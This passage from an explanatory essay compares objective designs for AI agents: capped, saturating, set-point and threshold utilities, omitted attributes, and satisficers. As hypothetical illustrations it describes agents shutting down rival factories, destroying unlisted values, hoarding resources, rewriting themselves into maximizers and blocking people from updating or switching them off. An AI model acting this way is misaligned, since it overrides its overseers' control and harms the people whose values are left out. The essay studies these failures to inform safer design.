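The logarithm has no upper bound, so it only increases the prize needed to justify a gamble. An agent with that objective would give up its 20 paperclips for a 1% chance of 10¹³³. The function x / (1 + x) stays below 1, so a 1% chance of any number of paperclips is worth less than 0.01, while a single certain paperclip is worth 0.5.

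Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call an agent reckless if it would trade any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently better. They prove the general result that an agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper bound. For the agent to prefer a gamble with probability p of winning, the prize must be worth more than 1/p times the sure thing. Such a prize always exists if utility is unbounded, but not if utility is bounded and p is small enough.

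An agent whose objective has a ceiling will still accept some gambles. The saturating agent would prefer the 90% chance to a certain 8 paperclips, which score 0.889. It may also become bolder as it accumulates paperclips. Suppose a coin toss will either gain it 11 paperclips or lose it 10. With x / (1 + x), the agent refuses the toss while it has 219 paperclips or fewer and accepts it from 220 onwards. With Forethought's function, it refuses however many it has. Forethought chose the function partly to keep AI systems from becoming more inclined to rebel as they get richer.

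Some bounded objectives even encourage an agent to gamble when it is below its target. Another comment on Armstrong's post describes a utility of 1 if the outcome passes the target and 0 otherwise. This resembles a cap, but if the target is 9 paperclips, 8 are worth no more than none. The agent will give up a certain 8 for a 1% chance of 9, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.01 rather than 0. An agent with the objective min(x, 9) would keep the 8, since it values the gamble at only 0.09.

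A threshold on expected value gives the least protection, because the earlier lottery, with its 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, can meet it. Armstrong's satisficer has this kind of threshold. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, but the lottery would satisfy it just as well. Anyone judging a design described as a satisficer should therefore check whether the limit applies to each outcome or to the average.

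### Ceilings without floors

The squared-error objective has a maximum of 0 but no minimum. A chance p of missing the target by M lowers the expected score by p × M², as much as a certain miss of √p × M. A one-in-a-million chance of a million surplus paperclips therefore lowers the expected score by a million points, as much as a certain surplus of 1,000. Making no paperclips loses only 9² = 81 points, so the agent would shut the factory down to avoid the risk.

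That caution may be welcome, but if the objective counts paperclips wherever they are and the risk comes from a rival's factory, the agent has an equally strong reason to shut down the rival's factory. Under the absolute error, −|x − N|, the same risk lowers the expected score by only 1 point, while making nothing lowers it by 9, so the agent would keep its own factory running. Both formulas are set-points with a ceiling of 0 and no floor, but they lead the agent to respond differently to a small risk of a large excess.

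Forethought's function also has a ceiling and no floor. *Risk-Averse AIs* illustrates the consequences with an AI system that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, where x is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. The system is offered a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips, with a one-in-100-million risk of 2,000 red ones. The utility of 2,000 red paperclips is 1 − e²⁰, or about −485 million. Multiplied by its probability, this contributes −4.85 to expected utility, while the blue paperclips can contribute at most 1, so the system rejects the offer however many blue paperclips it includes.

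The danger is greater if the system's goal is human welfare instead of paperclips. Forethought warns that such a system might refuse useful instructions because they slightly raised the risk of a hellish future, or might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Forethought advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

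Adding a floor creates a different problem. Suppose the designers count every miss of more than 10 paperclips as a miss of 10, so that the worst possible score is −100. An agent that is already certain to miss by 10 cannot score any worse, so it will accept any gamble that might improve its score, even one that risks a surplus of a billion. Beckstead and Thomas describe the same choice in general terms. An agent without a floor will accept a certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one, while an agent with a floor will sometimes refuse to make a harm vastly smaller if that makes the harm slightly more likely. A designer has to decide which of these is less dangerous for the task, and readers cannot tell from the word "bounded" which one the designer chose.

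### The general argument about bounded utility

Philosophers and economists have argued for three centuries about whether a rational agent's utility should have an upper limit. The debate began with a coin game, whose history appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In one version, a player wins 1 coin if heads first comes up on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds half a coin to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play.

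The mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested two solutions in 1728. One was to cap the utility of money at 2²⁴ coins, or about 17 million, on the grounds that 20 million coins are of no more use to a person than 10 million. This makes the game worth 13 coins. The other was to use the square root of the prize as its utility, which has diminishing returns but no ceiling and makes the game worth about 2.9 coins. If the prizes grow faster, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 coins, and so on, the expected utility under the square root is infinite again. Under the cap, it stays finite however large the prizes are.

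*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* adds the philosopher Vann McGee's argument that an agent with unbounded utility can face an infinite series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. One commenter replied that this is a fact about infinite sums, where regrouping the terms can change the result, and that nobody concludes from such sums that there must be a largest whole number.

Attempts to derive a ceiling on utility from the axioms of rational choice are also inconclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that continuity forces utility to be bounded because it rules out outcomes of infinite value, but utility can have no ceiling even when every outcome has a finite value, as when it equals the number of paperclips. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms imply a bound, but *utility need not be bounded* modifies them to allow unbounded utility.

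The main argument against a ceiling is that it makes an agent implausibly timid. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Someone who accepts 50,000 swaps will almost certainly die that night. But someone whose utility from x years is x / (1 + x) stops after the third swap, keeping a ticket for 1,000 years rather than 10,000 to avoid reducing the probability by a tenth of a percent. Beckstead and Thomas also object that, under a ceiling, the value of helping people here could depend on how many good lives there are in distant galaxies, since those lives may already bring the total close to its maximum.

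These objections have little force against a limited order for paperclips. A designer can count only the paperclips in the bin, and can give a machine a modest task without believing that value itself has an upper limit. The objections matter much more when the objective stands for something like human welfare, because an agent with a cap on lives saved would have no reason to save anyone beyond the cap.

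### Ties

An objective capped at nine paperclips gives the same score to every plan that is certain to produce at least nine. Bending nine pieces of wire by hand scores 9, and so does converting the Earth into paperclips. The objective gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid extreme plans, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks the tie. A set-point objective, which rewards making exactly nine, no longer scores larger numbers of paperclips the same as nine, but it still gives the same score to every way of making exactly nine, including destructive ones.

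A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* observed that a satisficing agent is not well defined until someone specifies how it chooses between options that both satisfy its goal. Ordinary maximizers can also face ties, but another comment noted that they would rarely find many exactly balanced strategies in the real world. Someone then suggested that the agent could prefer to finish quickly. The reply was that this would make it a maximizer of speed, and a factory machine maximizing speed could do a lot of damage. Any score that breaks ties works as a second, lower-priority objective, so a design with one capped objective may have two, and the second may have no limit. Exact ties also become rarer under uncertainty, because one plan is usually slightly more likely to reach the target than another.

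*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents designed to keep the expected total of some quantity within a target range and to choose among the qualifying plans using performance and safety criteria. Safety therefore depends mostly on these secondary criteria. They also have to exclude bad gambles, because an even chance of 0 or 18 paperclips has an expected total of 9 and would qualify for a target range around 9.

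An agent can also break ties by habit. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyses RS, a learning rule for agents that repeatedly choose among actions with unknown average rewards. The rule multiplies an action's share of past trials by the amount its average reward exceeds or falls short of a satisfactory level. Suppose the level is 5. Action A has an average reward of 6 and makes up 80% of past trials, so its value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Action B has an average of 7 but makes up only 20%, so its value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The agent sticks with A, which is good enough and familiar, even though B appears better.

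If the satisfactory level is 10, the values become 0.8 × (−4) = −3.2 and 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, and the agent switches to B because it has tried B less. When no action can reach the level, the agent never settles on one.

### A satisficer with a single reward

This suggests that an agent can satisfice with only one objective. Vamplew and colleagues show how to build such an agent in their 2024 paper on utility-based reinforcement learning. In their example, several agents gather resources, and the designers don't want any agent to take more than it needs at the others' expense.

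Earlier satisficing methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning had the agent shift its attention to another objective once it had enough of the first. Some used a hard threshold for each objective, and others used a curve that gradually reduced an objective's weight. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with only one objective has nothing to shift its attention to. Making its utility curve less steep doesn't help, because the agent will still try to climb it. They therefore propose a utility that falls once the agent has enough:

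u = −|ω − R|

Here R is the total discounted reward and ω is the satisfactory amount. If ω is 9, a total of 8 scores −1, a total of 9 scores 0 and a total of 20 scores −11. The earlier methods needed a second objective to give the agent something better to do than collect more of the first. Here one objective is enough, because the score falls once the total exceeds ω. A flat cap would also remove the incentive to continue, but it would leave the agent indifferent to the surplus.

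The formula penalizes a surplus as heavily as a shortage, so an agent that has collected too much has a reason to get rid of some. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a more tolerant version, which scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. Because this version depends only on the average, an even chance of 0 or 18 paperclips would again get the full score. The formula of Vamplew and colleagues has the same weakness if designers apply it to the average return. If they apply it to each run separately, the gamble scores −9.

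Designers could get the same behaviour by changing the reward itself. Vamplew and colleagues prefer to put the limit in the utility function, so that designers can compare policies for several values of ω and look for a value at which the agent does the task adequately without harmful side effects. They propose this method but do not test it.

Designers often speed up learning with shaping rewards, which are small extra rewards for steps in the right direction. Under certain conditions, these do not change which policy is best for an ordinary maximizer. For an agent aiming at a fixed total, however, they count towards ω, so the agent might reach its target partly by collecting them. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that designers may have to treat the shaping reward as a second, separate objective, so that the agent can still tell how much of the real reward it has.

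## Change the number and the shape of the objectives separately

In a small problem about land, we can change the number of objectives and their shape one at a time. A factory stands on ten units of land. The agent uses x units to make paperclips, one per unit, and leaves the other y units as orchard, so x + y = 10. It knows exactly what each division will yield, and all divisions take the same effort, so neither risk nor effort affects the choice.

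### Ten units of land

| Objective | Number of objectives | Ceiling on the score | Paperclips (x) | Orchard (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | one | none | 10 | 0 |
| ln x | one | none | 10 | 0 |
| x / (1 + x) | one | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| min(x, 4) | one | 4 | anything from 4 to 10 | the rest |
| −(x − 4)² | one | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2x + y | two | none | 10 | 0 |
| 2 ln x + ln y | two | none | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 2x / (1 + x) + y / (1 + y) | two | 3 | 6.03 | 3.97 |
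| min(x, 4) + min(y, 4) | two | 8 | anything from 4 to 6 | the rest |
| −(x − 4)² − (y − 4)² | two | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent maximizing 2x + y clears every tree in the orchard, even though the orchard has its own term in the objective. When the agent instead maximizes the single objective −(x − 4)², which has no term for the orchard, it leaves six units standing.

With 2x + y, moving a unit of land from orchard to paperclips gains 2 points and loses 1. That rate is the same for the last tree as for the first, so the agent has no reason to stop before the orchard is gone. This is the corner solution that Pihlakas warned about. No choice of weights makes an agent that maximizes a linear sum prefer a mixture. If the orchard counts for more, the agent plants trees everywhere and makes no paperclips, and if the two count equally, every division of the land gets the same score.

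Logarithms do produce a mixture. A little more land adds 2/x per unit to the paperclip term and 1/y per unit to the orchard term. The best split makes these gains equal, so x is twice y, which gives 6.67 and 3.33. The logarithm has no ceiling, so a ceiling cannot explain why the orchard survives here. The two saturating terms do have ceilings, and they divide the land in nearly the same way. Both designs have diminishing returns, which are therefore a third possible cause, alongside the number of objectives and their bounds.

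Diminishing returns lead the agent to divide its resources only if it has more than one objective, though. With ln x as its only objective, the agent still puts all ten units into paperclips. If it has a second objective, it can put units into that instead once more paperclips would add less value than the alternative.

Diminishing returns also don't limit the total an agent takes. An agent maximizing 2 ln x + ln y uses all of a thousand units of land, 667 for paperclips and 333 for orchard, and would use all of a million. If both objectives are capped at 4, the agent needs only eight units, however much land there is, although it is then indifferent about the rest. Diminishing returns can help keep an agent from neglecting one goal for another, but someone who fears that it will take everything should look for a cap or a set-point.

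### Exceptions in both directions

The corner solution depends on the land as well as the objective. Suppose each product becomes harder to make as the factory makes more of it, so that the land limits production to x² + y² = 100 instead of x + y = 10. An agent maximizing 2x + y now chooses x = 8.94 and y = 4.47. The objective is still a linear sum of two unbounded counts, but the curved limit leads the agent to make both products. The rule for combining the scores can have the same effect. Under the original limit, an agent maximizing min(x, y) chooses 5 of each, although neither count has diminishing returns.

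Bounded objectives can also end in a corner, as the saturating pair does if the weight on paperclips rises from 2 to 121 or more. With all the land in paperclips, the last sliver of land still adds at least 121/(1 + 10)² = 1 point per unit, while the first sliver of orchard would add at most 1, so the agent never plants a tree. With logarithms, the agent always leaves some orchard, because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero. But if the weight on paperclips is 1,000, that orchard is only about 0.01 units. Caps that the agent cannot reach have no effect. On a ten-unit field, for example, 2 min(x, 12) + min(y, 12) is the same as 2x + y.

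### An early experiment: soft maximin

Smith and colleagues, who wrote the review of multi-objective learning, tested different ways of combining objectives in small grid worlds. They call their approach soft maximin. Maximin means making the lowest score as high as possible, and the soft version gives low scores the most influence without ignoring the others. The agent applies a function to each objective's score X and adds up the results. The function they came to prefer is ln(X + 1) for gains and 1 − e^(−X) for losses, so a score of 3 adds 1.39 and a score of −3 subtracts 19.09.

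Every agent had the same two objectives. One rewarded progress on the task, and the other penalized side effects. In the bottle tasks the agent had to deliver two bottles, and whenever it carried both at once it had a 10% chance of dropping one at each step along the way. In another task it could take a short cut through doors, which it was supposed to close behind it, and in the last it had to push a box aside without wedging it into a corner. A third score, which the agents never saw, judged the outcome. The researchers compared their curve with a plain sum and with a strict priority rule that pursued safety up to a threshold and only then considered the task. These are the hidden scores after 5,000 practice runs, averaged over 100 repetitions:

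| Task | Plain sum | Soft maximin | Priority with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Box | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

The number of objectives is the same in every column, so it can't explain the differences. In the doors task, an agent scores 25 if it takes the short cut and leaves two doors open, and 43 if it closes them. The researchers also ran the tasks with the side-effect penalty at a hundredth of its normal size, and the plain-sum agent still scored 25 with the doors and −4 with the box. So at the original weights, its second objective had almost no effect on its behavior in those tasks.

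The plain sum caught up when the researchers made the penalty larger. With a penalty ten times the original size, the plain sum scored 43 with the doors, and with one a hundred times the original size, it scored 40 with the box, as good as any agent in the table. Each task offers only a few sensible plans, and a linear sum with the right weights can pick the right one. The curve therefore partly made up for untuned weights, but unreliably, since soft maximin also needed a larger penalty to solve the box task.

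Its clearest advantage over the priority rule came during learning. With breakable bottles, it averaged 6.54 over the practice runs, compared with 1.81 for the priority rule. The priority rule's agent sometimes stalled because every way of finishing the task carried too great a risk of breaking a bottle. With the box, the priority rule scored far higher.

Another experiment tested curvature separately from ceilings. An agent moved between a food tile and a drink tile, and collecting either resource used up some of the other. The plain-sum agent learned to settle on one resource, a corner solution. The researchers then compared two curved agents, one using the soft maximin curve, which has no ceiling, and the other using −e^(−X), which can never exceed 0. Both balanced food and drink, and the ceiling made almost no difference to the proportions. The unbounded agent spent 56.9% of its time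 on the drink tile and 10.8% on the food tile, while the bounded agent spent 56.3% and 10.6%.

The bound did make a difference when the researchers added gold, which the agents could accumulate without using it up. As the value of a visit to the gold tile rose from 0.1 to 1.6, the unbounded agent collected more gold, and at the top value it gathered about 413 units more than the bounded agent over 5,000 steps. The bounded agent's visits rose at first and then fell, because it soon had nearly all the satisfaction that gold could give it. The researchers count the unbounded agent's response as an advantage because they want an agent that notices a large opportunity, but a designer worried about hoarding would prefer the bounded agent.

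The experiment is a limited test of safety. The curves apply to average rewards, so the agent might still accept a coin toss over which objective to abandon. The side-effect objective also covered much of what the hidden score penalized, so the agents had to balance the objectives they were given more than cope with missing ones.

### Leaving something out

Now let people also value woodland, z, so that x + y + z = 10, and let the designers forget to mention it.

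| Objective | Paperclips (x) | Orchard (y) | Woodland (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| ln x + ln y + ln z | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| min(x, 3) + min(y, 3) | at least 3 | at least 3 | anything from 0 to 4 |
| −(x − 3)² − (y − 3)² | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The logarithms that protected the orchard do not protect the woodland. The woodland earns no score, so the agent loses nothing by taking land from it and gains score by using every unit for the objectives that do count.

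Adding ln z solves the problem because the new objective includes the woodland, not because the agent now has three objectives. If the designers had added a term for staples instead, the agent would still have three objectives, but it would give 3.33 units each to paperclips, orchard and staples, and the woodland would still vanish.

Under the caps, the agent may leave four units of woodland, but it doesn't have to, because of the ties described earlier. Under the set-points, it leaves exactly four, because any further paperclips or fruit trees would count against it. That protection is accidental and lasts only while the agent has no other use for the land, such as storing spare parts or fencing the orchard.

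### The theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the woodland result. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility U rises with every attribute, and so does a constraint function C, which must stay at or below zero and corresponds to the limited land. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, its floor. The designers write a proxy that includes only J < L of the attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

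Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. The proof is that if some woodland remained, the agent could clear a little of it and use the room to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster, because the floor might not be so bad.

The main theorem gives a condition on U and C under which it is a disaster. From any acceptable state, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable. When this condition holds, optimizing any continuous proxy that always rises with the attributes it includes will push people's utility below any given level, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the result does not hold for some proxy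 and some course of optimization.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from a little more of it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. If every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, the condition holds under some technical assumptions, including that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to use of the constraint. These diminishing returns are in what people value, and they make the agent's optimization more harmful, because people soon have all the paperclips they want while each further loss of the omitted attribute hurts at least as much as the last.

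The outcome can depend heavily on the floor. Suppose we replace the woodland with groundwater, w, which the factory can pump far below its natural level, and set x + w = 10. People's utility is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−w), which peaks at 1.99 when x and w are both 5. The agent counts only paperclips, so it pumps the water down to the floor.

| Lowest possible water level | Paperclips | People's utility |
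|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 11 | −0.72 |
| −5 | 15 | −146 |
| −10 | 20 | −22,024 |

If people's utility were x + w, it would be 10 in every row, since each unit of water given up would yield a paperclip that people valued just as much. The loss is unlimited only if people have diminishing returns and an attribute can fall very far.

Land cannot fall below zero, so the theorem does not imply unlimited harm in the woodland case. The loss is also bounded in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration, in which a content recommender affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy includes only two of them, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. If no attribute can go below zero,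 the final state puts 7.07 into each of the two attributes in the proxy, for a total of 14.1, whereas an even division among all four would give 20.

This limits the theorem less than it may seem to, because an attribute doesn't have to fall forever for its fall to do terrible harm. The amount of breathable air can't drop below zero, for example, but people would suffocate well before it got there.

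The theorem covers every proxy that keeps rising, so it applies to an agent maximizing x / (1 + x) just as it does to one maximizing x, and the ceiling of 1 offers no protection. It also covers a proxy that mentions 999 of 1,000 attributes. It does not cover capped or set-point proxies, because these stop rising. An agent with a capped proxy does not have to drive an omitted attribute to its floor, but it still may, so this does not prove such proxies safe.

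### Remedies that leave the proxy's shape alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, neither of which limits the proxy. One is to forbid the agent to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the woodland starts at 3 units and must stay there, the agent can divide only the other 7, and any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain for people. But the agent has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

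The other remedy is for people to check on the agent at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the agent off. This fails in the worst case, because an agent might destroy any amount of woodland to make one more paperclip, and only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, taking from the omitted attributes only what it needs for the others. If the proxy also includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough changes are sure to help. People must still be able to react faster than the agent changes the world, and the agent must not stop them from updating the proxy.

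Combining the remedies gives the best result. At each stage the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps everything else fixed. Suppose people's utility is ln x + ln y + ln z and the land starts out as 1 unit of paperclips, 2 of orchard and 7 of woodland. The agent first evens out paperclips and woodland, giving 4, 2 and 4. It then evens out orchard and paperclips, giving 3, 3 and 4, and then paperclips and woodland again, giving 3.5, 3 and 3.5. The land approaches 3.33 of each, the best possible division, although the agent never has more than two objectives at a time. People still have to keep the full list of values in their own heads, because they need to know all the sensitivities to choose each pair.

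### Would a longer list protect what it omits?

In the 2011 discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the reader who questioned Armstrong about agents with several targets argued that a longer list of values would help even with those it leaves out. The reader suggested that the more values an agent considers, the more likely it is that any missing one is entangled with something on the list. This would make the missing value harder to neglect, perhaps exponentially harder as the list grows. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, and an agent that had to meet targets for a large share of them might be unable to find a plan that completely failed the rest. Armstrong agreed that combining all the utilities was sensible, but not that the result should be a satisficer.

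This is an argument for many objectives, but it depends entirely on the entanglement. In the theorem's model, attributes affect one another only by competing for the same resources. There, a longer list helps people because it leaves fewer values out, but it does nothing for the values it still omits. In the recommender example, with equal weights in the proxy, total utility ends at 10 when the proxy mentions one attribute, 14.1 when it mentions two, 17.3 when it mentions three and 20 when it mentions all four. Any attribute the proxy omits gets nothing.

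With set-points, a longer list of objectives can even hurt a value that it omits, because each objective uses some of the ten units. With each set-point at 3, one objective leaves seven units for everything else, two leave four, and three leave one.

The argument is stronger when a listed value depends on the missing one. Let z now be wildflowers, which feed the bees that pollinate the orchard, so that the amount of fruit is the smaller of y and 4z. An agent maximizing the sum of the logarithms of paperclips and fruit chooses 5 units of paperclips, 4 of orchard and 1 of wildflowers. It protects the flowers although no one listed them, but it keeps only as many as the fruit requires, whereas people who valued all three equally would want 3.33 units. And if the agent invents a pollinating machine that takes up less room than the flowers, it will replace them. Entanglement that holds under ordinary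 conditions may not hold for an agent that is good at finding new ways to do things, which is the kind people worry about most.

A more general result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure, in bits, how much information a proxy carries about what the agent's designers want. They prove that, under conditions they regard as natural, a sufficiently capable agent that optimizes a fixed proxy for outcomes brings about a catastrophe unless the proxy carries a prohibitive amount of this information. In their account, nearly all possible outcomes are almost worthless to people, and the present state of the world is much better. An untrained robot falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world, most likely into one of the worthless states. A longer list of objectives adds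 information, but on this account even a long list may carry far too little.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designers' true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the catastrophe doesn't require a reward that can fall without limit. The model also allows the proxy to contain ties, as a capped objective does. The agent breaks ties by a fixed order unrelated to what people want, so capping the proxy does not by itself avoid the result.

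### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

Even a complete list may not be enough, because proxies often simplify what people value instead of omitting part of it. Neth (2026) gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, such as measuring test scores when the aim is education. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth found the theorem on omitted attributes insightful but too narrow, because a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the values it stands for.

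Cross and colleagues follow this up by studying proxies that rise with every attribute people care about and differ from people's values only in how they trade the attributes off against each other. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares, as its owners do, about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One such proxy makes the agent give up satisfaction entirely and serve as many cheap meals as it can. In general, if the possible outcomes are bounded, such a proxy can lead to any outcome in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, so if people would hate any of these outcomes, some such proxy leads to it.

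Ceilings do not prevent this kind of failure either. In another of their examples, an agent sets two railway switches, and both its values and people's lie between 0 and 1. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent's values are the same except that it gives the crash a 1, so a maximizer causes the crash. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 would accept three of the settings, including the crash.

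Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They say the likelihood would depend on which proxies a training process tends to favour. The land problem suggests that diminishing returns would reduce but not eliminate the damage from a wrong trade-off. If people want equal shares and the designers mistakenly give paperclips a hundred times the weight of anything else, an agent maximizing a linear sum leaves no orchard or woodland. If it maximizes 100 ln x + ln y + ln z instead, it takes 9.8 units of land for paperclips and leaves about 0.1 units each of orchard and woodland.

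## Check whether a limited objective still rewards extreme effort

The agent in the land problem knew what each division of the land would yield. Real agents are uncertain about the results of their actions, so even a modest objective can give them a reason for unlimited effort. An agent that wants four working paperclips can never be certain that it has them, so it can always do something more to raise the probability that it does.

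### The argument from certainty

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a limited objective can still reward extreme effort. Suppose programmers tell an AI to make one million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting and recounting the paperclips has a higher expected utility than halting. The AI could then turn more and more of the world into equipment that serves its goal, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

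For example, suppose an agent's utility is 1 if at least four paperclips work and 0 otherwise, and each paperclip works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the agent makes five, it succeeds when all five work (0.9⁵ = 0.59049) or exactly one fails (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.32805), so its chance of success is about 0.919.

| Paperclips made | Chance that at least four work | Score if each paperclip costs 0.01 |
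|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.869 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.924 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.927 |
| 8 | 0.9996 | 0.920 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.900 |

The utility can never exceed 1, but the agent still makes as many paperclips as it can if the objective doesn't penalize making them. The tenth paperclip raises the chance of success by only about 0.00006, but that is enough for the agent to make it.

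A set-point changes the form of the extra effort. If the agent's score is minus the squared distance from four working paperclips, making four gives an expected score of −0.52 and making five gives −0.70, so the agent makes four. The risk of faulty paperclips still lowers its expected score by 0.52 points, which it can recover by testing and repairing what it has made. It might therefore fill the world with testing equipment instead of paperclips.

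Adding a second objective doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the agent also scores a point for having at least four working staples, which are as unreliable as the paperclips, and each paperclip or staple takes one piece of wire. With ten pieces, the agent makes five of each, and with a thousand, it makes 500 of each. The second objective changes how the agent divides the wire, but the agent still uses all of it.

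### Putting a price on effort

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes a version of Bostrom's argument in which an agent that has made 32 paperclips keeps testing them and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. That condition is important because each further test is worth much less than the last, so even a small downside to testing can make stopping the better choice.

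In the last column of the table, the designers subtract 0.01 from the agent's score for each paperclip. The seventh paperclip raises the chance of success by 0.013, which outweighs the penalty, but the eighth raises it by only 0.002, so the agent stops at seven. The stopping point depends surprisingly little on the size of the penalty. With a penalty one ten-thousandth as large, the agent stops at twelve.

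The penalty works only because the first part of the objective has a ceiling. An agent that scored one point for every working paperclip would expect to gain 0.9 from each, however many it had, so a penalty of 0.01 per paperclip would never stop it from making more. The bound therefore adds a lot of safety here, but only when combined with the penalty.

The price is itself a second term in the objective:

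u = (1 if at least four paperclips work, otherwise 0) − 0.01 × paperclips made.

Although the penalty can be counted as a second objective, it restrains the agent because it applies to what the agent would otherwise overuse. The staples were also a second objective, and they didn't make the agent stop.

For the same reason, the penalty limits only what it applies to. Suppose the agent can also inspect and repair its paperclips, and each round of inspection halves the chance that a paperclip is faulty, from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on. If inspections carry no penalty, the agent does best to make only four paperclips and inspect them forever. After four rounds its score is 0.935, better than the 0.927 it got from seven uninspected paperclips, and every further round brings it closer to 0.96. The agent makes fewer paperclips than before, but nothing limits the electricity it uses for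 inspections.

Bostrom allows that an AI's goal could include a penalty for strategies that affect too much of the world. Such a penalty could cover inspections and anything else the designers failed to think of, if they could define what counts as an effect. A penalty measured in real resources, such as energy or metal, is easier to define but may not stay large enough to restrain the AI. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make resources so easy to collect that an AI would gather them even for a very small benefit. Once an AI had launched one self-reproducing space probe, for example, the probe's descendants could gather material with almost no further effort from the AI.

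The cost also has to appear in the agent's objective, not just fall on its owner. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted by Willison in 2026, complained that "Work costs nothing to an LLM" (large language model). Programmers write concise code partly because their own time is limited. Cantrill argued that an unchecked language model keeps adding code and makes a system larger instead of better.

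### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

A threshold is another way to avoid endless checking. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success can make five paperclips and stop. Armstrong begins *Satisficers want to become maximisers* by noting this advantage over a maximizer with bounded utility, which might count its paperclips obsessively. He then argues that a satisficer that can modify itself may not remain a satisficer.

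Armstrong compares a maximizer and a satisficer that have the same abilities and care about the same utility U. The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So unless others punish an agent for being a maximizer, expected U is at least as high with the maximizer in charge. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold. It could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self, which is easier if rewriting itself is simple. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found a very good way to forbid them from becoming maximizers.

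The argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, not that a satisficer would choose it. A satisficer has no preference between two acceptable plans, so it picks the easier one reliably only if its tie-breaking rule favours ease. One reader suggested that a satisficer might even avoid trying to take over the world, because the attempt would arouse opposition, and could instead make modest demands that people were likely to grant.

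Another reader, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its threshold. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, and her expected total would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

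The example depends on the threshold and on Sally's inability to bind her future self. If she needed only 8.5 paperclips, she could stay as she was. If she could choose a complete strategy before the show and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would often behave like a maximizer already. A reader replied that such an agent would still be closer to the original satisficer, because it could use its old tie-breaking rule to choose among strategies that reached the threshold.

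### Where the threshold belongs

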